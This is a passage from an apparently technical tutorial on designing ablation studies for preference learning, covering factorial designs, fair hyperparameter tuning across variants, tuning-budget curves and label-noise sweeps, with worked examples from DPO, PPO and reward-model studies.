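| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without DER | −1.06 | −0.86 | −0.80 | −0.54 |
| With DER | −0.43 | −0.20 | +0.54 | +1.13 |

The three components together gain 2.19. Their credits vary a great deal with the design:

| | Added alone | Removed from the full system | Shapley value |
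| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DER | 0.63 | 1.67 | 1.100 |
| Thompson | 0.26 | 1.33 | 0.745 |
| CVaR | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.345 |
| Sum | 1.09 | 3.59 | 2.190 |

The order of importance is the same in every column, but the measured effect of Thompson sampling is five times as large when it is removed as when it is added. The paper's explanation is that DER acts as a gate, because the other two components can do little until DER pushes the model towards unfamiliar molecules. The scores for Thompson sampling fit this explanation well, since its interaction with DER is 0.71 without CVaR.

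They fit CVaR less well. CVaR adds 0.20 by itself, 0.23 with DER, 0.26 with Thompson sampling and 0.59 with both, so DER alone is not enough to produce the larger contribution. A remove-one study would have shown only the 0.59.

### The cost of a factorial design

Each additional on/off component doubles the number of cells in a full design, so four components need 16 cells and ten need 1,024. With five seeds per cell, a full design for four components takes 80 training runs, while a remove-one design takes 25.

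Full designs are therefore more common where runs take little compute. *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) tested every combination of four optional components in a search algorithm. Each of the 16 variants ran 30 times on each of 29 test functions, for a total of 13,920 runs. One component made results worse on average, and there was no evidence that another had an independent effect.

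An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference. If single runs have variance $\sigma^2$ (the square of the standard deviation) and each cell contains $n$ independent runs, a cell's mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Variances add up whether the means are added or subtracted:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_A - y_0) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_{AB}-y_A-y_B+y_0) = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

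With a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds and five runs per cell, the standard error (the typical error of the estimate) is 0.44 points for a simple difference and 0.63 for the interaction. The team needs twice as many runs per cell to measure the interaction as precisely as the simple difference.

The factorial design estimates average effects efficiently. A's average effect is the mean of its effects with and without B, so its estimate uses all four cells and, with $n$ runs per cell, has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With 20 runs in total, that is $0.2\sigma^2$. If the team splits the 20 runs evenly among the baseline, A alone and B alone, the variance of A's estimated effect is $0.3\sigma^2$.

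A fractional design saves runs by testing only a chosen subset of the combinations. For three components, half of the full design could consist of each component alone and all three together. Each component is then present in two of these four combinations and absent from the other two, and the difference between the average results estimates its effect. But this difference mixes the component's own effect with the interaction of the other two.

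The error can be large. In the molecular results, the estimated effects from those four cells alone are 0.75 for CVaR and 0.81 for Thompson sampling, compared with 0.32 and 0.72 when averaged over all eight cells. The half design more than doubles CVaR's estimated effect because that estimate includes part of the strong interaction between DER and Thompson sampling. A small fraction is therefore safe only if the team has good reason to expect weak interactions.

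*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studies systems that look up documents before they answer. Their eight design choices produce 30,720 combinations, too many to test in full, so an algorithm picked 242. It started from a random selection and repeatedly swapped in the combination that most improved the precision of the estimates. The analysis estimates 232 quantities, which leaves only 10 degrees of freedom, or spare pieces of information, for judging the noise.

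### A stepwise comparison of DPO and PPO

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to rank the components of preference learning. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm used in RLHF with a separate reward model. The study examined four factors: the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used to train the policy. The researchers started from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and changed one factor after another.

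| Step | Average benchmark score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | |
| DPO on the best preference data | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO instead of DPO | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| Mixed training prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

They ranked the factors in the same order, with data first, then algorithm, reward model and prompts. Lambert, a co-author, likewise wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that algorithms usually differ less than popular datasets do.

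The steps alone don't establish this ranking. The first step both introduces preference training and uses the best available dataset, so a mediocre dataset would probably have produced some of the 4.2 points too. Each later factor was added to a system that already had the earlier improvements, as B was in the sequence where it added 1 point instead of 3.

Reversing the order would not fully solve the problem. Ordinary DPO has no separate reward model to enlarge and generates no answers to new prompts, so the switch to PPO has to come before the larger reward model and the new prompts. Of the 24 possible orders of the four factors, 8 meet this condition, and the table shows one of them.

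Ivison and colleagues also tested some components in combination. They ran both algorithms on five datasets, and they crossed the size of the reward model with its training data and the policy's prompts. On GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger reward model added 5.0 points when trained on the UltraFeedback dataset but only 0.5 when trained on a mixture of datasets. This interaction of −4.5 points is almost as large as the bigger effect, so the benefit of a larger reward model depended heavily on its training data. The effect of the prompts also varied. With a policy based on Llama 3, mixed prompts lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9, compared with a drop of 0.4 points in the original sequence.

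Switching from DPO to PPO changes both the loss and the training data. PPO trains on answers that the current policy has just written, whereas ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later separated these changes by testing DPO with both kinds of answers and comparing it with GRPO, a relative of PPO. All versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

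| Training | Math500 (accuracy) | AlpacaEval (win rate, GPT-4 judge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, fixed answers | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, fresh answers | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, fresh answers | 58.1 | 75.2 |

On the mathematics test, fresh answers added 5.0 points to DPO, while changing the loss made a difference of only 0.6 points, less than either standard error (1.2 and 1.3). DPO still reached 58.9 when the model that wrote the answers was updated only every 100 training steps, so the answers didn't need to be perfectly fresh. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, fresh answers added 29.9 points, but the loss also mattered, as DPO scored 7.9 points higher than GRPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 3.9 points higher than DPO with GPT-4o as judge.

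These results suggest that much of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO comes from fresh answers. They are only indirect evidence about the 1.2 points in the earlier study, because these experiments used GRPO instead of PPO, and different training data. Lanchantin and colleagues also did not test GRPO with fixed answers, because the method's theory assumes fresh ones, so the interaction between loss and freshness cannot be calculated. The order of online and offline methods may also depend on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the order differed between models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

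### A missing combination in the TIPO ablation

An ablation table with four rows is not necessarily a two-by-two design. In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates phone apps for users who put either privacy or convenience first. For each task, annotators recorded one action sequence for each type of user. The sequence that suits the user is the chosen one, and the other is rejected. The two often differ in length, so the researchers padded the shorter one with "no action" placeholders.

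Their method, TIPO, applies DPO's loss to each pair of aligned steps and multiplies the step's score difference $z_t$ by two factors:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log\sigma(m_t\,\alpha_t\,z_t)$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for steps that matter more to the user's preference. The gate $m_t$ is 0 if the chosen sequence has a placeholder at that step, and 1 otherwise. Compliance measures how closely the agent's actions follow the user's preference. Persona distinction is the share of tasks in which the agent behaves recognisably differently for the two types of user.

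| Variant | Compliance | Persona distinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 31.94 | 59.26% |
| Gate only | 35.52 | 59.26% |
| Weights only | 38.93 | 62.96% |
| Gate and weights | 46.22 | 66.67% |

If the DPO row is the baseline, the gate alone adds 3.58 points of compliance, the weights alone add 6.99, and the two together add 14.28. This is 3.71 points more than the sum of their separate gains, a positive interaction in line with the paper's conclusion that the modules complement each other.

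But the DPO row repeats the result of the ordinary DPO baseline, which compares whole sequences. Switching off both modules in TIPO would leave a step-by-step version of DPO, and the table has no row for it. If that version scored $x$, the interaction would be

$$46.22 - 35.52 - 38.93 + x = x - 28.23$$

At $x = 35$, the interaction would be nearly 7 points and the gate alone would add only half a point. At $x = 28$, there would be almost no interaction. The formula gives some reason to expect overlap, because the gate changes nothing at steps where the weight is already zero. Compliance falls by 10.70 points without the weights and by 7.29 without the gate, and these results don't depend on the missing row. But the table gives no error bars, and the persona-distinction figures correspond to 16, 17 and 18 tasks out of 27, so each step between them is a single task.

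*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) has a similar gap in an otherwise careful design. It compares ways of building DPO training pairs, using the same prompts, candidate answers and settings, with three seeds per version. One version drops a rule about which answers may serve as chosen or rejected, and another drops a set of controls on matters such as coverage and repetition. No version drops both and keeps the rest. The fourth version picks pairs at random, but it also assigns "chosen" and "rejected" at random, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping both. Three more training runs, one per seed, would have completed the two-by-two design.

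## Giving every variant a fair setting of its hyperparameters

An experiment can include every combination of components and still mislead if all the systems train with hyperparameters that suit only one of them. Hyperparameters are values that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, and the constant $\beta$ in DPO. Developers normally tune them on the full system. If they then remove a component without retuning, the reduced system may do badly only because the hyperparameters no longer suit it, and they would wrongly attribute the difference to the component's removal.

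### A margin that disappears after retuning

Suppose a team trains a reward model with and without an extra loss term, at four learning rates, and measures these pairwise accuracies:

| Learning rate | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the term | 70.6 | **72.0** | 71.1 | 68.0 |
| Without the term | 66.2 | 69.0 | **71.9** | 70.3 |

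The team developed the full system at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, and at that rate the term appears to add 3.0 points. But the reduced system does best at $4\times10^{-6}$, perhaps because its gradients are smaller and it needs larger steps to make the same progress in the same number of updates. With each system at its own best rate, the margin is 0.1 points. If the team had used $4\times10^{-6}$ for both, the reduced system would have scored 0.8 points higher than the full one. The term and the learning rate interact, as two components can.

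### Three policies for choosing settings

| Policy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared settings | What happens if we remove this component and change nothing else? | Favours the system for which the team chose the settings |
| Published defaults | What will a user get by running each method as its developers recommend? | The defaults come from different models, datasets and amounts of tuning |
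| Equal tuning budget | How well can each variant do after the same amount of tuning? | Multiplies the number of training runs |

Shared settings are reasonable for a developer who wants to simplify a finished system and lacks the resources to retune it. Published defaults are convenient for comparing whole methods, but researchers may disagree about a method's proper settings, as they do for SimPO, a relative of DPO discussed in a later section. To show that a component provides something retuning can't replace, researchers need to give every variant an equal tuning budget.

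In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) applied this last policy to DPO and seven related losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, normally have no $\beta$ and learn from example answers and preferences in a single stage. The researchers gave both a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning and added a $\beta$, with $\beta=1$ reproducing the original preference term. Adding $\beta$ improved both methods. After tuning, the seven alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse, so many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared.

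One design choice still mattered after tuning, namely whether the loss depends on the difference between the two answers' scores or treats each answer separately. Because the researchers had to modify ORPO and ASFT to tune them on equal terms, the experiment is better evidence about the losses than about the two methods as published.

### How much the settings matter in DPO

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and $\beta$. They used five sizes of the Qwen3 language model (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters). After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one pass through 258,622 preference pairs from the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset. They tested all five sizes on the same 3×3 grid, with learning rates of $1\times10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-6}$ and $4\times10^{-6}$ and $\beta$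 values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They extended the grid where other values looked promising, reaching 18 settings at 4B.

They evaluated every resulting policy on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, for which two language models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the answers separately. The other seven are static tests of abilities such as school mathematics and common sense. The chat results below use the Qwen scores unless noted otherwise.

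One of the chat benchmarks produces an Elo rating, a scale best known from chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in other units, and a lead of $d$ points corresponds to a probability of winning of

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

At 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved the model by 176 points over supervised fine-tuning, a win probability of 73.3%. The choice of two hyperparameter values therefore made a larger difference than preference training did, and the worst settings left the model below the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. In an ablation, an unlucky setting could easily hide the effect of a useful component or make a useless one look essential.

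To compare settings across benchmarks with different scales, Mahadik and colleagues standardised the scores on each benchmark and averaged them into a combined score $Z$. They then defined the regret of choosing setting $i$:

$$\text{Regret}_i = \frac{Z_{\max}-Z_i}{Z_{\max}-Z_{\min}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best setting in the comparison and 1 for the worst.

### Transfer between model sizes and datasets

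A team with little compute might tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. To test this, the researchers ranked the nine shared settings at each size by chat performance and calculated the rank correlation between sizes, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The rankings were similar for the two smallest models (0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82). But every correlation between a small and a large model was negative (−0.72 to −0.13), so settings that ranked high on the small models tended to rank low on the large ones.

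On all eleven benchmarks combined, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with $\beta=0.01$ was the best shared setting for both the 0.6B and 1.7B models. It was nearly the worst at 4B, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret at 8B was only 0.287. Similarity in model size was therefore a poor guide to whether a setting would transfer.

The researchers also repeated the 3×3 grid with another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, starting from the same fine-tuned models. They took the best setting on each dataset and calculated its regret on the other.

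| Model size | Best on Dolci, used on UltraFeedback | Best on UltraFeedback, used on Dolci |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other. This is a serious problem for ablations of the comparison data, because a team that tunes on one dataset and then swaps in another without retuning favors the first.

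It's less clear that the content of the data is responsible. UltraFeedback supplied only 60,000 training pairs, so those runs made about 469 updates, compared with about 2,031 on Dolci. All the best settings on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate in the grid, as one would expect if short runs need larger steps. The limits on prompt and answer length also differed. Training on 60,000 randomly chosen Dolci pairs would help separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the content.

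Mahadik and colleagues also caution that the best setting in a grid may not be the optimum if it lies on the edge, because something better may lie beyond it. On the combined score, every winner on Dolci had $\beta=0.01$, the lowest value tested, and every winner on UltraFeedback had the highest learning rate in the grid. In the invented example above, a search that stopped at $2\times10^{-6}$ would have picked that rate for both systems and left the false margin of 3 points in place. A team should extend the range whenever a variant does best at its edge.

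Each setting also had only one training seed, so small differences between settings may only reflect differences between seeds. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the reversal between small and large models, since it should scatter the correlations around zero and all six were negative. However, the six are not independent, because they come from only five models. The best setting in any one grid is much less certain than the reversal.

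### Validation loss as a selection signal

Comparing validation loss, which is the training loss calculated on held-out pairs, takes the least compute of any way to choose settings because it requires no generated answers and no judge. Mahadik and colleagues calculated it on 1,300 pairs and checked how well the setting with the lowest loss performed on the benchmarks. Averaged over the five model sizes, that setting's regret was 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all of them together, so it was typically about halfway between the best and worst settings, or closer to the worst. At 0.6B it was the worst setting for chat, although the two judges ranked the settings differently at that size (their rank correlation was −0.27, against 0.90 or more at the larger sizes).

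One reason is that $\beta$ scales the implicit rewards, so changing it changes the loss even if the policy stays the same. For the DPO pair in the first section, the loss is 0.48 at $\beta=0.04$ and 0.63 at $\beta=0.01$.

To remove this effect, the researchers compared learning rates only within the same $\beta$. The correlation between low loss and the combined benchmark score still ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B, so $\beta$ can't fully explain the result. They also tried the share of *training* pairs on which the implicit reward favours the chosen answer. That measure ranked the learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models, but not for the three larger ones.

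Validation loss did better in preliminary searches, which covered a wider range of settings with 20 trials per size. There, the setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. Those models had a different form of supervised fine-tuning, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A wide range is also likely to include some terrible settings, which make a mediocre choice look better because regret is measured relative to the worst setting. Validation loss may therefore help reject very bad settings even if it can't pick the best one.

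All of this evidence concerns DPO policies judged by their output. Mahadik and colleagues did not study explicit reward models judged by pairwise accuracy, where the validation loss is much closer to the outcome of interest.

They recommend tuning on several benchmarks that reflect the intended use. The choice of benchmarks matters because, at 4B, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ did best on the chat benchmarks and $2\times10^{-6}$ did best on the static ones. Tuning this way takes more compute, but partial runs can reduce the amount. After 600 of the 2,031 updates, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. A team could train nine settings for 30% of the full length and finish only the best three, which would take the equivalent of 4.8 full runs instead of 9. This carries some risk, because the setting that led early did not always finish first.

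### Separate data for tuning and for the final comparison

If a team tries many settings and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck, and the luck grows with the number of settings tried. A full system tuned over 30 trials will gain more from luck than a reduced system tuned over three, even if the two are equally good and every setting works equally well. A later section examines this bias.

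The usual remedy is to divide the labelled pairs into three sets. The team trains each variant on the training set, chooses its settings on the validation set, and compares the chosen versions on the test set, which was not used to choose them. Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints on RewardBench without this separation.

Validation data can still help a team choose settings, even though validation loss has a poor record. A team that cares about the quality of written answers can choose settings by judged quality on one set of prompts and use another set for the final comparison.

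### Performance as a function of the tuning budget

Even with separate data, which variant wins can depend on how much tuning each one receives. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials, where a trial is one training run with one randomly drawn hyperparameter setting.

Suppose a team runs $B$ trials and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}$ to $v_{(B)}$. To estimate how well it would have done with only $n$ trials, it can average the best score over every possible set of $n$ trials:

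$$\hat V_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\; v_{(j)}$$

The fraction is the share of sets in which $v_{(j)}$ is the best score. The calculation uses runs the search has already produced, so it needs no extra training. It requires that the settings were drawn independently at random, so it doesn't apply to a search that uses earlier results to pick the next setting.

Say five trials of the full system give accuracies of 66, 69, 70, 71 and 72, and five trials of the reduced system give 69.5, 70.0, 70.2, 70.5 and 70.8.

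| Number of trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 69.6 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Reduced system | 70.2 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.8 |

The reduced system is the better choice with a single hyperparameter trial, but the full system is ahead with two or more, and its lead grows with more trials. The component raises the best attainable accuracy but makes the system more sensitive to its settings, and reporting only one margin would hide this.

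*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formula above to correct an earlier one by Dodge and colleagues. The earlier formula in effect allows the same trial to be drawn more than once, which makes the estimate too low on average. In the example, it gives the full system 70.7 for two trials instead of 71.0. The error can change which method ranks first, as Tang and colleagues found in simulations based on real tuning results. With 25 trials per method, the earlier formula wrongly put a simple network ahead of a better one at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

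They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to calculate confidence intervals by resampling the observed scores. With 50 trials and a budget of 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. The right-hand end of such a curve is therefore not very reliable, because it depends on a few of the best runs.

In practice, too, which model does better can depend on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional neural network, sorting film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below about 10 trials, and the network was better beyond that. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

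Dodge and colleagues point out that giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The network took 39 seconds per run and logistic regression took 1.6, so with equal trials the network got about 25 times as much running time. The search ranges matter too, because people already know which values work for a familiar method. In an ablation, the familiar method is usually the full system, and a search range centred on its best settings favours the full system even when the number of trials is equal.

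A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still support a conclusion in one direction. If a reduced system with little tuning beats a heavily tuned full system, more tuning of the reduced system won't reverse the result. If the full system wins, the cause may be the component, the extra tuning or both. Readers can judge this only if a paper gives the search ranges, the number of trials and the rule for choosing among them. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language technology, and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges.

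### An equal budget for seventeen algorithms

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each algorithm an equal tuning budget, with more than 3,500 training runs in total. They report comparing seventeen algorithms, though their table of win rates lists eighteen. All policies started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model, and the tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless answers. A learned reward model supplied the rewards for both tasks, and the researchers also tried a rule-based reward for summaries.

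Each algorithm had three hyperparameters. Two were common to all the algorithms, namely the learning rate and the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The third was specific to the algorithm, such as the number of answers per prompt in GRPO. Most algorithms had three values for each hyperparameter, which makes 27 combinations, but a few had only two values for the third, which makes 18. The researchers chose the hyperparameters after consulting the methods' original developers, which reduces the risk of an unfair search range.

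They picked promising runs by reward and by overlap with reference texts. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, then judged the chosen policies against the starting model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates:

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
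| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE with baseline is an older and simpler relative of PPO, IPO is a variant of DPO, and DQN was originally developed for video games. Spangher and colleagues conclude that simple methods can match or beat PPO. They name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning, which trains the policy to imitate the best of several of its own answers, as consistently strong. That description is hard to justify for IPO, which barely beat the starting model on the second task.

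The differences among the top algorithms are also small relative to the noise in this test. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true difference of 10 points between two algorithms would appear as only 4 points. The gap between PPO and the leading group is more credible because it appears on both tasks. The DPO in this study trained on fresh answers, so its lead over PPO doesn't contradict Ivison and colleagues, whose DPO used a fixed set.

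Giving every algorithm the same number of trials also didn't ensure that each reached its best performance. Most performed best at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest in the grid, so many of the optima may lie outside the grid. An algorithm that needed an even lower rate would have ranked too low.

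## Designing a sweep over label noise and other stresses

Some components help only under bad conditions. A filter for doubtful labels has few wrong labels to catch in a clean dataset, so an ablation on clean data could make it look useless. To find out whether the filter works, a team has to run the system with and without it at increasing levels of label noise.

### Choosing the stress and its levels

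The stress should match the claim. If a component is supposed to protect against careless annotators, random label flips are a suitable test. If it is supposed to protect against annotators who favour long answers, the wrong labels have to favour long answers too. (A sweep can also vary how strongly a policy is optimised against the preference model, which the next section covers.)

The levels should include conditions that the system is likely to meet. For label noise, agreement between annotators gives a rough idea. If two annotators each err independently on a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

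$$a = (1-\epsilon)^2+\epsilon^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \epsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Annotators who agree on 68% of pairs would therefore each have an error rate of 20%. The true rate may be lower, because people also disagree when their tastes differ. Noise levels above the realistic range can show where the system collapses, but at 50% random flips the labels contain no information.

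Each equal increase in the flip rate $\epsilon$ adds more difficulty than the one before. Random flips multiply the signal in each label by $1-2\epsilon$, as derived below, so a team needs roughly $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many labels for the same precision. This is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%, so much of the damage may occur between 30% and 40%. For dataset size, doubling at each step makes more sense than adding a fixed amount.

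If a team only wants the average slope, it should put all its runs at the two extreme levels. This halves the variance of the estimate compared with spreading the same runs evenly over five levels. But two levels can't reveal a sudden collapse or where one variant overtakes another.

Every sweep needs an unstressed control that uses the same code, data and seeds as the other levels. "Unstressed" often means only that the researchers added no noise. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset that already contained the errors and disagreements of 100 crowd workers. If a share $\epsilon_0$ of the labels is wrong at the start and a random share $\delta$ is then flipped, the total error rate is $\epsilon_0+\delta-2\epsilon_0\delta$, because some flips correct a mistake. For example, if 20% of the labels are wrong at the start, flipping 30% gives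 a total error rate of 38%.

The team should repeat the runs at every level, because results may vary more between seeds when conditions are bad. A later section calculates how many runs this takes. Both variants should train on the same corrupted labels, as in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. It also helps to keep the pairs flipped at 10% flipped at 20%, so that each level only adds noise. The team should also check the hyperparameters at the highest level, since a variant tuned on clean labels may do better with fewer updates once a third of the labels are wrong.

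### How random flips change a preference

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability $p$, and a program flips each label with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the pair. The recorded label favours A if the person chose A and the program left the label alone, or if the person chose B and the program flipped it:

$$p' = (1-\epsilon)\,p+\epsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\epsilon)\,p+\epsilon$$

For the wax example, with $p=0.77$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the recorded probability is 0.66. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this probability gives a score difference of 0.67 instead of 1.2. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to setting $\epsilon=0.05$ in the same formula, because half of the random answers are right by chance.

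As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ is above one half whenever $p$ is. With unlimited data, uniform flips would leave the preferred answer in every pair unchanged. Flips do harm because real datasets are limited and because the flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which score differences have to add up. If A leads B by 1.2 and B leads C by 1.2, A leads C by 2.4. After 20% flips, the recorded probabilities correspond to differences of 0.67, 0.67 and 1.10, but the first two add up to 1.34. No three scores can match all three differences, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

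### Noisy training labels and noisy test labels

The same formula describes what happens when the *test* labels are noisy. Let $a$ be the share of test pairs that a model orders correctly. If the errors in the test labels are independent of the model's errors, its measured accuracy is

$$a' = (1-2\epsilon)\,a+\epsilon$$

At $\epsilon=0.2$, a model with 80% clean accuracy scores 68%, and one with 76% scores 65.6%. The gap between them shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, although neither model has changed. In general, the noise multiplies the gap by $1-2\epsilon$.

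A sweep over training-label noise measures how that noise changes the model. It should use the same clean test set throughout, because noise in the test labels only makes the measurement worse. Suppose that without noise the full system has a true accuracy of 80% and the ablated one 76%, and that at 20% training noise these fall to 78% and 70%. The component's effect has doubled from 4 to 8 points. If the team also flips 20% of the test labels, it will measure 66.8% and 62%, and the effect will seem to have grown only to 4.8 points.

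If the label errors are not independent of the model's errors, a model with a true accuracy of 80% could have a measured accuracy anywhere from 60% to 100% when 20% of the test labels are wrong. It is 100% if the label errors fall on exactly the pairs that the model gets wrong, and 60% if they all fall on pairs that it gets right. A model that has learned the annotators' bias for long answers will therefore look better than it is when the same annotators label the test set.

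### Reading the gap between two curves

The component's effect at stress level $s$ is

$$\Delta(s) = M_{\text{full}}(s)-M_{\text{ablated}}(s)$$

where $M$ is the measured result, such as pairwise accuracy. Here are four invented patterns for $\Delta(s)$, in percentage points, as the flip rate rises:

| Pattern | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant gap | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | The component helps, but not by resisting noise |
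| Widening gap | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.1 | The component limits the damage from noise |
| Crossing | −1.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | The component is a burden on clean data and pays off above about 13% |
| Squeezed gap | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | Both variants are close to guessing |

The full system can have the highest curve at every noise level and still lose as much to noise as the ablated one. A constant gap between their curves therefore shows that the full system performs better at each level, but not that it is more robust to noise.

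Readers need each variant's accuracy as well as the gap between them, because accuracies near chance or near 100% leave little room for a difference. If both variants have fallen to about 51%, a small gap is not evidence that the component has stopped working. On an easy test where both variants reach 98% without noise, the gap may widen later only because noise has lowered their accuracies to a range where differences can appear.

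Some papers report the share of the original performance that remains under stress. This can be misleading for pairwise accuracy, because random guessing already gives 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 60% keeps 86% of its accuracy but loses half of its advantage over guessing.

A difference between two slopes needs its own test. Suppose each ten-point increase in the flip rate lowers accuracy by 1.6 points without the component and by 1.0 with it, and both slopes have a standard error of 0.6. The fall of 1.6 is 2.7 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant, and the fall of 1.0 is only 1.7. But the slopes differ by 0.6, and the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.6^2}$, or about 0.85, so the data are quite compatible with equal slopes. The separate tests therefore don't show that noise hurts the ablated system but not the full one.

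The appropriate test fits both curves together:

$$M = a+b\,c+d\,s+g\,c\,s$$

Here $c$ is 1 with the component and 0 without it, so $\Delta(s)=b+g\,s$. The coefficient $b$ is the component's effect without stress, and $g$ is the change in that effect for each unit of stress. To claim resistance is to claim that $g$, the interaction between the component and the stress, is positive. If both variants use the same seeds and corrupted labels, the team can calculate $\Delta(s)$ for each seed and estimate $g$ from those values, which removes the variation the variants share.

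### An order that changes as flips are added

Yuan and colleagues studied reward models for simulated robots. One of them, PrefMoE, contains four experts, each of which produces its own rewards for a clip of behaviour. A small network called the gate sets each expert's weight based on the clip. With a single expert, PrefMoE becomes an earlier model, PrefMMT, so comparing the two is a proper ablation, although four experts also have more parameters than one.

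The researchers also tested RIME-offline, which uses three small networks and discards or temporarily flips labels that disagree strongly with their predictions. They used each reward model to train policies on six movement tasks, with five seeds. These are the average normalised scores:

| Reward model | No added flips | 30% added flips | Average loss per 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | about 74 | 3.4 |
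| PrefMMT (one expert) | 77.4 | 57.0 | 6.8 |
| RIME-offline | 67.3 | 59.8 | 2.5 |

PrefMoE leads throughout, and its gap over PrefMMT widens from 6.9 to about 17 points. PrefMMT starts 10.1 points ahead of RIME-offline, but RIME-offline overtakes it by 20% added flips and leads by 2.8 points at 30%. If both had declined steadily at their average rates, PrefMMT would still have been slightly ahead at 20%, so the decline must be uneven. Interpolating between only the two end levels would therefore have placed the crossing too late.

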